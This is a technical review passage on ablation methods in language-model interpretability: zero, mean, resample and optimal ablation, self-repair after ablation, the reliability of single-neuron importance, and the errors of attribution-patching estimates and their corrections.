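Changing the replacement value removes the constant unit's false effect, but the other unit's average effect stays small. To see that effect clearly, a researcher has to look at the inputs where the unit fires.

Zero ablation also misses the information a unit carries when it is inactive. The second unit is already at zero on 99 inputs in 100, so zeroing it there changes nothing. But a value of zero rules out the rare input, and the output would be wrong if the unit fired. Resampling can reveal this, because one draw in 100 replaces the 0 with a 4 and shifts the output by 8.

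Random resampling is not enough for units that fire very rarely. If a sparse autoencoder's latent fires on one token in 100,000, a researcher who draws 100 replacement values at random will get all zeros 99.9% of the time. The test then misses the same effects that zero ablation misses, unless the researcher deliberately picks replacements from tokens on which the latent fires.

### Lost information and misleading replacements

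Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or ends up with a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

Even mean ablation can spoof. Suppose a unit is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only its absolute value. The sign carries one bit that an observer can decode but the network does not use. Both zero and mean ablation set the unit to 0, which changes the absolute value from 1 to 0 on every input and may do a lot of damage. Setting the unit to 1 or resampling it does no damage.

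Li and Janson propose optimal ablation because it minimises spoofing. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total, but adding random noise to a unit is not, because some of the original value remains. They prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation.

To prove this, let g(a) be the average loss when the unit is set to the constant a on every input. A total ablation may draw its replacement at random, but the draw is independent of the input, so the resulting average loss is an average of g(a) over the values drawn. That average cannot be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(a*). Setting the unit to a* also removes all its information about the input, so any extra damage from another total ablation must come from spoofing.

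Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2 small by ablating its attention heads (the parallel parts of each attention layer) and feed-forward layers one at a time. Each prompt mentioned two people and stopped where the model should name the one who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss by 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By these figures, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was not caused by lost information.

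The ranking of components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a matched prompt with different names. They consider this the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompts exist. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

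Spoofing can also make effects look more widespread than they are. In one test on the larger GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the original outputs of five attention layers at a time and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. When they hid the subject with random noise, the most important group of layers restored 20% and a range of middle layers restored an average of 7%. When they used an optimal constant instead, the figures were 43% and 1.7%. Most of the middle layers' small apparent contribution thus depended on how they hid the subject.

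The constant used in optimal ablation has no formula, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent, which would take a lot of compute to repeat for every neuron in a large model. The constant also depends on the inputs used to fit it. It cannot favour the correct name in a particular prompt, but it could make names in general more likely. If the component normally does this too, optimal ablation will not count that effect as part of the component's contribution.

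Dropout can also make zero a fair replacement, since a network trained with it has learned to work with some units set to zero. But Li and Janson point out that such training also encourages redundancy, which reduces the effect of removing any one unit.

### Where zero and mean ablation agree

Zero and mean ablation give similar results when a unit's average is close to zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found that this holds for most of the individual values that attention heads compute before their final linear map. They ablated a random half of these units in several models, using the usual methods and also peak ablation, which sets a unit to its most common value. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

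| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B (text) | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral-7B (text) | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large (text) | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Results for the three constants differ by at most four points, and for the image model the differences are within the variation between runs. Resampling did far more damage in the text models. It changes a unit's value more than a constant does, and here the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which may produce unusual activations.

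A minority of the units were not centred on zero. Some had two common non-zero values, so their average could be a value they seldom take. The choice of replacement value matters most for the units not centred on zero, but ablating half of all units at random gives little evidence about them.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied feed-forward neurons in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they scored neurons with two gradient-based methods and selected those that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then ablated each task's neurons and measured accuracy on all six tasks, which gave 180 results per scoring method.

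The drops in accuracy under zero ablation and those under mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 for one scoring method and 0.80 for the other. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons that scored highly on at least 75% or 85% of examples, the correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98. They were between 0.90 and 0.97 for attention heads and whole feed-forward layers.

The effects were also similar in size. Li and Subramani measured the extra accuracy a model lost when they ablated a task's neurons instead of the same number of random ones, as a share of its original accuracy. With the first scoring method, the average was 49% under both kinds of ablation. With the second, it was 50% under zero ablation and 45% under mean ablation. The largest differences were in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, where the figure fell from 48% to 39% and from 49% to 36%.

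The choice between zero and mean ablation therefore hardly affects broad conclusions about these sets of neurons. But the sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the two methods may still give different results for a single neuron. The way neurons are selected also makes agreement more likely. A neuron's score depends on how much its value changes between two versions of a prompt, and a neuron with the same value on both gets a score of zero, so the sets are unlikely to include constant units, for which zero and mean ablation disagree completely.

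Both methods can also miss units that matter on some inputs but not others. Li and Subramani repeated the zero ablations with sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts like those about two people. Zeroing the 256 latents that scored highly on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Zeroing the top-scoring tenth of latents for each prompt instead made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. The second test removed more latents, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 per prompt, so the comparison is not exact. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

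### Self-repair

Even an ablation without spoofing can understate what a unit does in the intact network. Correlated units can hide one another's effects because they already carry the same information before the ablation. In self-repair, later components change their output after a researcher ablates an earlier one, which makes up for part of the loss.

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing a component's direct and total effects on a word's logit, the score that a model converts into the word's probability. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit when all other components are held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let the later layers recompute their outputs.

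In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablating a layer in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and took replacement values from 15 other prompts. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the ablation can also disrupt later layers.

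After the ablation, a later attention layer raised the correct word's logit more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the most likely word lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the size of the response.

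The two mechanisms have different implications for whether the network uses a component. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component x that always equals some property u of the input, and an output

y = x + f

where f comes from a later component. If f always equals −x, the output is zero before and after x is ablated. If f is normally zero but changes to u when x is removed, the output is u both times. Ablation shows no effect in either case. But in the first, x never influenced the output, while in the second it supplied the whole output until the researcher removed it.

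Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They measured self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct word and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

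"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found that several families of models partly compensate for an ablated attention head, especially in later layers. The amount of this self-repair varied by token, even for the same head. It could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's direct effect on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. An average over tokens hides this variation.

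Some self-repair comes simply from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual-stream vector by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

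Suppose the correct word's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost contribution, without any other component replacing the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, though they consider this figure rough. Zero ablation changed the length of the vector more than mean ablation or resampling did. Among the tokens where one head of a small model had its largest direct effect, the scale factor fell on 100% under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resampling.

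This mechanism also applies to small units. If one unit adds a tenth as much to the residual stream as another, in the same direction, removing it has about a tenth of the direct effect and changes the scale factor by about a tenth as much. Normalisation therefore restores roughly the same share of the effect for both units.

Individual feed-forward neurons can also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one head had its largest direct effects. On over 40% of them, a single one of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the lost effect. The neurons involved changed with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than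 16% of the tokens examined.

Neither direct effect nor total effect is enough on its own to judge a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through later layers. A component with a small total effect may still contribute when it is present, even though the network can do without it. Rushing and Nanda expect self-repair to do limited harm to searches for the most important components, since a few components have far larger effects than the rest and would still stand out if self-repair hid part of those effects. But for units with small effects, hiding part of the effect could determine whether a researcher counts them as important.

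### Single neurons and groups

Measurement error is another problem for units with small effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) tested whether the importance of single neurons can be measured reliably. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that writes out its reasoning before answering school mathematics problems. The model has 250,880 feed-forward neurons, 8,960 in each layer. Mishra measured how much ablation raised the model's loss on the words of its reasoning.

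Mishra made a sham edit to the model, no larger than a rounding error, to find the smallest change in loss worth interpreting. The edit changed the loss by about 0.0001. Ablating one neuron changed it by a median of 0.000024, about a quarter as much.

Mishra then split the data in half, ranked neurons or groups of neurons by their effect in each half, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two halves gave the same order.

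| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The rankings of single neurons in the two halves were almost unrelated. The negative correlation for groups of three has no obvious meaning and suggests that chance alone can change these correlations substantially. The 0.37 for groups of 30 is therefore weak evidence of a real ranking. The rankings became reproducible at 100 neurons, and the correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups. The effect of a group also rose above the rounding level at about 100 neurons.

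In Mishra's study of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effects of ablating single neurons did not add up to the effect of ablating their group. Ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the groups, but the 100 separate effects summed to a decrease in loss in all 50. The typical group effect was about a tenth the size of the sum.

Mishra describes this as cancellation between neurons. But effects that merely cancelled would still add up to the group's effect, so the result must come from interactions between neurons, errors in the single-neuron estimates, or both. A simple case shows how interactions could produce it. Suppose that ablating G neurons together changes the loss by

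−0.00002 · G + 0.00000022 · G²

Ablating one neuron then changes the loss by about −0.00002, so the neuron appears slightly harmful. Over 100 neurons, these individual changes add up to about −0.002. But ablating all 100 together raises the loss by 0.0002, because the second term grows with the number of pairs of neurons. The group is therefore useful, even though removing any one neuron while the others remain has almost no effect.

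Estimation error is also a serious possibility. Random errors would make about half of the sums positive, so they cannot explain 50 negative ones, but a small bias in the same direction for every neuron could. Mishra estimated the neurons' effects with a gradient-based approximation. It failed a preset check against true ablations of single neurons (rank correlation 0.65), so Mishra draws conclusions only about groups. The neuron experiments cover only one family of models and one kind of task.

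A single neuron can still have a measurable effect. Removing one neuron from the name-copying group described earlier changed the model's predictions drastically, although nearly all the other neurons in those layers were already switched off. Mishra's results also suggest that some neurons stand out. Ablating the 1% of neurons with the highest importance scores (about 2,500) raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups of up to 10% of the neurons raised it by at most 0.085. A ranking can therefore separate a small set of important neurons from the rest, even if the order of the rest is mostly noise.

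Ablation can also miss a component's effect if it measures only the final answer. After the model has written out its reasoning, the text usually contains the answer already, so predicting it is little more than copying. In the four models that Mishra tested, the loss on the answer was between 0.0001 and 0.004 with the reasoning in view, and 1.2 to 1.7 higher without it. Ablating a component that helped to work out the answer may therefore leave the final words almost unchanged. In two small models, the share of problems solved was 28 and 32 percentage points lower when Mishra removed the attention heads that seemed least important for the final answer than when the heads removed were those that seemed least important for the reasoning.

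The limit of about 100 neurons is specific to this test. The model used 16-bit numbers, so higher precision would reduce rounding error, and more text would reduce differences between the halves. But every test has some limit, so a near-zero result for one neuron shows only that its effect is too small for that test to detect. In Mishra's model, if removing any one of a layer's 8,960 neurons raised the loss by 0.0001, each effect would be at the level of rounding error. If those effects simply added up, removing the whole layer would raise the loss by about 0.9 and make perplexity nearly two and a half times as high.

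## How importance rankings treat small units

Ablating every unit separately takes too long in a large model, and the effects of the weakest units are hard to tell from rounding error. Researchers therefore usually rank units by a score that is faster to compute and ablate only those at the top. If the score depends too heavily on a unit's size, small units rank low and are not tested.

### From a unit's value to its effect

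Ranking neurons by activation magnitude, |h|, can place a neuron above another that contributes more to the output. For example, a neuron with an activation of 6 that adds 0.02 to the correct word's logit per unit of activation contributes 0.12. On the same token, a neuron with an activation of 0.3 that adds 1.5 per unit contributes 0.45. The first neuron ranks higher because its activation is 20 times larger, although it contributes only about a quarter as much to the logit.

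A common improvement is to multiply the activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector:

|h| · ‖w_out‖

Rescaling a ReLU neuron does not change this product, but the length of the outgoing vector does not show whether its direction affects the output. If both outgoing vectors have length 2, the scores are 12 and 0.6, and the units are still ranked in the wrong order.

Wanda, one of the pruning methods that Yin and colleagues used, scores single weights instead of whole units:

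|W_ij| · ‖x_j‖

W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖x_j‖ is the norm of input j's values over a sample of text. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output separately. If the two neurons fed straight into the logit and had the same activations on every token, their weights would score in the ratio 0.12 to 0.45, which is the right order. However, the squared score divided by the number of tokens is w²(μ² + σ²), the same expression as for zero ablation, so Wanda gives a high score to a large input that never varies. It also measures only the effect on the layer's output, not on the network's final output.

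Attribution patching includes the later layers by using a gradient. If h′ is the value that would replace h, and M is a measure of the final output, such as the correct word's logit, the estimated effect is

(h′ − h) · ∂M/∂h

With h′ = 0, the estimates are −0.12 and −0.45. Rescaling the unit by α does not affect them, because it multiplies the change in activation by α and divides the gradient by α. A unit with zero activation can also get a high score if its replacement value is not zero, whereas a score proportional to |h| would be zero.

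The gradient describes the output only close to the unit's current value. A second-order correction adds a term for the way the gradient itself changes:

½ · (h′ − h)² · ∂²M/∂h²

The Fisher estimate measures the change in all the model's next-word probabilities instead of one chosen number. If Δh is the change in a layer's activation vector, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately

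½ Δhᵀ G Δh

where the matrix G measures how sensitive the probabilities are to changes in each direction. The result is half the variance of the estimated logit changes, with each word weighted by its probability. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero, as it should, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If a unit changes only one word's logit, by c, and that word has probability p, the Fisher estimate is ½ · p(1 − p) · c². The table lists the scores for the two neurons.

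| Score | Neuron at 6 | Neuron at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation magnitude | 6 | 0.3 |
| Activation × length of outgoing weights | 12 | 0.6 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Fisher estimate, if each affects a word with probability 50% | 0.0018 | 0.025 |
| Fisher estimate, if the neuron at 0.3 affects a word with probability 0.1% instead | 0.0018 | 0.0001 |

In the last row, the neuron at 6 ranks first again, although zeroing the neuron at 0.3 would cut its word's probability by more than a third. A unit that matters only for improbable words gets a low Fisher estimate because those words make up little of the distribution. Someone studying how a model produces a particular rare word should therefore measure each unit's effect on that word's probability directly.

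### Activation magnitude and measured damage

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared activation magnitude with the Fisher estimate on one TopK autoencoder, trained on layer 12 of Pythia-410M. He selected 71 latents using 18 passages and tested them on 18 other passages, where 57 of the latents were active. For each of the resulting 303 combinations of latent and passage, he set the latent to zero and measured the exact KL divergence in the model's next-word probabilities.

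Activation magnitude had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured divergence, and the Fisher estimate had one of 0.997. Magnitude was thus a good guide in this experiment. Zeroing a latent with activation a and direction d changes the activation vector by −a·d, so the Fisher estimate is

½ · a² · (dᵀGd)

If the model were equally sensitive to every latent's direction, the term in brackets would be constant and both scores would give the same order. The correlation of 0.896 suggests that differences in sensitivity were modest compared with differences in activation. They can still change how individual latents rank. For example, a latent with activation 1 and sensitivity 9 scores 4.5, while one with activation 2 and sensitivity 1 scores 2.

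The experiment provides little evidence about the weakest activations because it could not include signals too weak to be among the autoencoder's k largest latents. A correlation over all 303 ablations can also be high even if the smallest effects are ranked poorly.

The figure of 0.997 also needs careful interpretation, because the Fisher estimate approximates the same quantity that Picozzi measured. The figure shows that zeroing one latent was a small enough change for the approximation to hold. The estimate also takes a lot of computation, because it requires either a separate derivative calculation for every latent or the whole matrix G, which has about a million entries in this model and differs from token to token.

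The best score depends on which output the researcher wants to explain. Attribution patching had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of a latent's effect on one selected word, compared with 0.525 for a ratio that divides the squared estimated effect on that word by the Fisher estimate. The ratio was better at predicting what share of the total change in probability fell on the selected word (0.935, compared with 0.506 for attribution patching).

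Comparing latents with similar activations tests more directly what magnitude does not capture. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They paired each one with randomly chosen latents from the same autoencoder whose average activation, when active, was between half and twice its own. They then zeroed each latent on the same tokens and measured the change in the word's logit.

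In about 7,200 comparisons on Gemma-2-2B, the single-token latents usually did more damage. On a scale where 0 means no tendency either way and 1 means that the single-token latent did more damage in every pair, the overall difference was 0.56 to 0.70, depending on the family of autoencoder. It was smaller in the quarter with the lowest activations (0.27 to 0.43) than in the quarter with the highest (0.69 to 0.83). Activation magnitude therefore does not determine a latent's effect on a given word, even among weak latents.

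The comparison favours the single-token latents in two ways. Cho and colleagues selected them because each one's direction closely matched the model's vector for a particular word, and then measured damage only to that word's logit. The controls had almost no effect on that logit, but the test would not have detected effects on the logits of other words.

To test whether direction explained the result, the researchers looked for controls whose directions matched the word's vector equally well. They found 315 in five layers. The single-token latents still did more damage in four layers, and the fifth had too few controls to draw a conclusion. But most effects were tiny. The median single-token latent in Gemma-2-2B lowered its word's logit by 0.002 in one family of autoencoders and 0.005 in the other.

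A latent's place in such a ranking also depends on the autoencoder. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the latent for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 in one autoencoder and by 2.72 in another. In a set of TopK autoencoders trained on an early layer, the average damage per single-token latent fell from 0.152 to 0.036 as the number of active latents rose from 25 to 100. A latent may therefore look unimportant in an autoencoder where more latents are active at once.

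A latent's rank also depends on its layer. Zeroing latents in late layers changed the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as zeroing those in early layers, but zeroing early ones disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much. Ranking all the model's latents together by their effect on that logit would therefore put many early latents near the bottom. Amjad and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked the neurons of two layers together.

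### Why gradient estimates miss units

Attribution patching is popular because it is fast. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Testing each one separately would take 2.7 billion runs of the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every activation from two forward passes and one backward pass.

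Researchers can catch overestimates by ablating the top-ranked units. Underestimates are more dangerous, because researchers will probably never test a unit that the method wrongly ranks near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues found that saturation and cancellation are two common causes of underestimates.

Saturation occurs when the gradient is nearly zero at the current value but much larger at the replacement value. For example, if only one token's key (the vector that other tokens' queries are compared with) changes, the attention a head pays to that token follows a sigmoid curve. If the input to the curve is −6 on the original prompt and 2 after the replacement, the attention weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88. But the slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, about 1/44 of the true rise.

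Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all the keys and queries in a model adds less compute than two forward passes. For feed-forward neurons, they take the gradient after the activation function instead of before it, so that the function's flat part does not hide the neuron's effect.

Cancellation occurs when a unit affects the output along several paths with opposite signs, as in self-repair. For example, a neuron might raise the correct logit by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

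To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute every unit's score and average the absolute values. This adds one backward pass per layer. Blocking the layer that carries a unit's indirect effect stops that effect from cancelling the direct one. On Pythia-12B, with a prompt about Barcelona and Spain, the method greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching had most underestimated. The benefit was smaller when they averaged over many prompts, because two paths that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

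*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines a more general source of error, which is that the output can follow a curve rather than a straight line as a component's value changes. In GPT-2, one attention head that helps detect repeated words had the 7th-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true value. A second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

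A head's output is a vector, so the correction replaces the squared change with δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the vector and H is the matrix of second derivatives, calculated through all later layers. Zhang and Wang also tried to correct estimates for neurons using the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, which is much easier to calculate. This gave errors of more than 750%, larger than with no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

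### Corrections and their cost

A second-order correction works best for small changes. For large ones, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps, recalculate both derivatives at the start of each step and add up the results. Applied to the attention weight that rises from 0.002 to 0.88, the methods give:

| Method | Estimated rise in attention |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | 0.02 |
| Gradient and second-order term | 0.10 |
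| Five steps, each with a second-order term | 0.92 |
| True value | 0.88 |

The second-order term alone hardly helps here because the curve's slope and curvature are both almost zero at the starting point. The intermediate steps reach the part where the curve rises.

Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Their tasks included completing facts and naming the person who receives something.

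| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction made the estimates for Pythia-410M worse because the changes in activation were so large that the second-order term overshot. On the factual task, even five steps left most of the error uncorrected. For feed-forward neurons measured after their activation function, the correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7%, because their effects were already nearly linear. Curvature is therefore a smaller problem for rankings of individual neurons than it might seem from the GPT-2 head example.

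The correction requires two backward passes per component, and the five-step version requires ten, whereas ordinary attribution patching can score all components with one. To save time, Zhang and Wang correct only estimates whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order term. In one test on GPT-2, this gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. However, activation patching, which replaces a component's value and reruns the model, takes only one forward pass per component. For a short list of suspect components, it would be exact and probably no slower than the correction.

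The test for suspect estimates is also least reliable for small components. Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of the change in activation, and again by the size of the true effect. The test distinguished good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in every quarter except the lowest.

An approach that takes less compute is to measure some effects exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. They rank a layer's neurons by estimated effect, divide the list into eight equal groups and measure a random sample from each group. They then use the median error in the sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They use their remaining exact measurements on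 the neurons with the largest estimates.

With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. It took 1 to 2 seconds per layer. The choice of sample mattered, because basing the correction on the neurons with the largest estimates raised the error in eight of nine settings. The errors for apparently important neurons were thus a poor guide to the errors for the rest.

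Adding the same constant to every estimate can change their ranking by absolute value, especially near zero. For example, a correction of 0.0003 turns estimates of 0.0001 and −0.0004 into 0.0004 and −0.0001, which reverses their ranking. But both methods found the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction mainly improves the estimated sizes of the other effects.

Zhang and colleagues also tried reusing errors measured on earlier prompts, this time for attention heads. This cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% for one Qwen model on a task about names. An error measured on one set of prompts therefore does not always apply to another.

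### Information gain and ablation

All of these scores estimate the information that the network uses. Researchers can also rank neurons by how well an observer can decode something from them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same neurons both ways in five Qwen and Gemma models, where a "neuron" is one dimension of an attention head's output. The prompts contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them.

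To measure decodable information, the researchers sorted each neuron's values into eight equally full bins. They then calculated the information gain, the mutual information between the bin and the kind of prompt (a request for network information or an ordinary arithmetic question). This score does not depend on a neuron's scale, so having small values does not lower it. To measure used information, they set the neuron to zero and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct answer's first token fell.

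The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three others, their top neurons were different dimensions of the same head. The rankings therefore agreed much more often on which head held the relevant information than on which neuron did. Kadir and colleagues suggest redundancy as an explanation, since several dimensions of a head may contain the same information.

The neuron that mattered most for the answer could also be a poor detector. In one model, the researchers used the top neuron from the ablation ranking to detect prompts that asked for network information. It scored such a prompt higher than another kind of prompt 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used the whole head did so 100% of the time.

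The scores disagree partly because they measure different things. A neuron that shows only whether the prompt asks for an IP address could have the highest possible information gain without helping the model choose the right digits. Another neuron could help copy the digits but have almost no information gain because it takes similar values on arithmetic questions. Information gain was also measured only at the last token, while the ablation covered all tokens. The experiment would more cleanly separate information that can be decoded from information the model uses if both scores measured information about the answer itself.

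Detectors based on one neuron also transferred poorly to new data. On records from an independent source, they did worse than guessing in three of the five models, while detectors based on whole heads still ranked pairs of prompts correctly at least 97% of the time.

### Ranking and checking small units

The evidence supports looking for small units that matter by multiplying each unit's activation by its outgoing weights or, better, by its gradient, so that rescaling the unit cannot change its rank. For an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, researchers should first correct for the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Ranking each layer separately is safer, because the same effect on the final logit can mean different things at different depths.

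A low score on one measure is not enough to dismiss a unit. Attribution patching can miss units because of saturation or cancellation, and Sarkar and Deka's results show that a unit's score with one replacement value can poorly predict its effect with another. One remedy is to calculate several scores with different replacement values and keep each unit's highest rank, so that a unit counts as unimportant only if every score places it near the bottom. If the question is what a unit encodes, a measure of decodable information belongs in a separate list, because combining it with an estimate of causal effect would mix two properties.

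The next step is to ablate random groups of low-ranked units. In Mishra's experiment, the effects of ablating a group were reproducible only when it contained at least about 100 neurons. A researcher with 10,000 low-ranked neurons could randomly divide them into 100 groups of 100, ablate each group, and split any group whose ablation does clear damage into smaller ones.

Kramár and colleagues also use random groups, but they choose many overlapping ones and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given unit with the average effect of groups that do not. They use the differences to calculate an upper limit on how large an effect the ranking could have missed. They assume that the effects of units roughly add up, which Mishra's results call into question. The limit also applies to one unit at a time, so it does not rule out a large combined effect of several units.

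Ablating random groups is also unlikely to reveal redundancy. If two of the 10,000 neurons are copies of each other, the chance that they fall into the same group of 100 is about 1%. Otherwise, one copy remains active and can compensate for the loss of the other. The researcher should therefore also ablate all the low-ranked neurons together. If this does damage but ablating each group separately does not, the cause may be redundancy or many effects that are each too small to detect.

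All of these tests need more than average text. For rarely active units, the researcher should search a much larger body of text for the tokens that activate them and measure the damage on those tokens separately. The tests should also include unusual examples and difficult tasks, where pruned networks lost abilities without the loss showing in their average accuracy.
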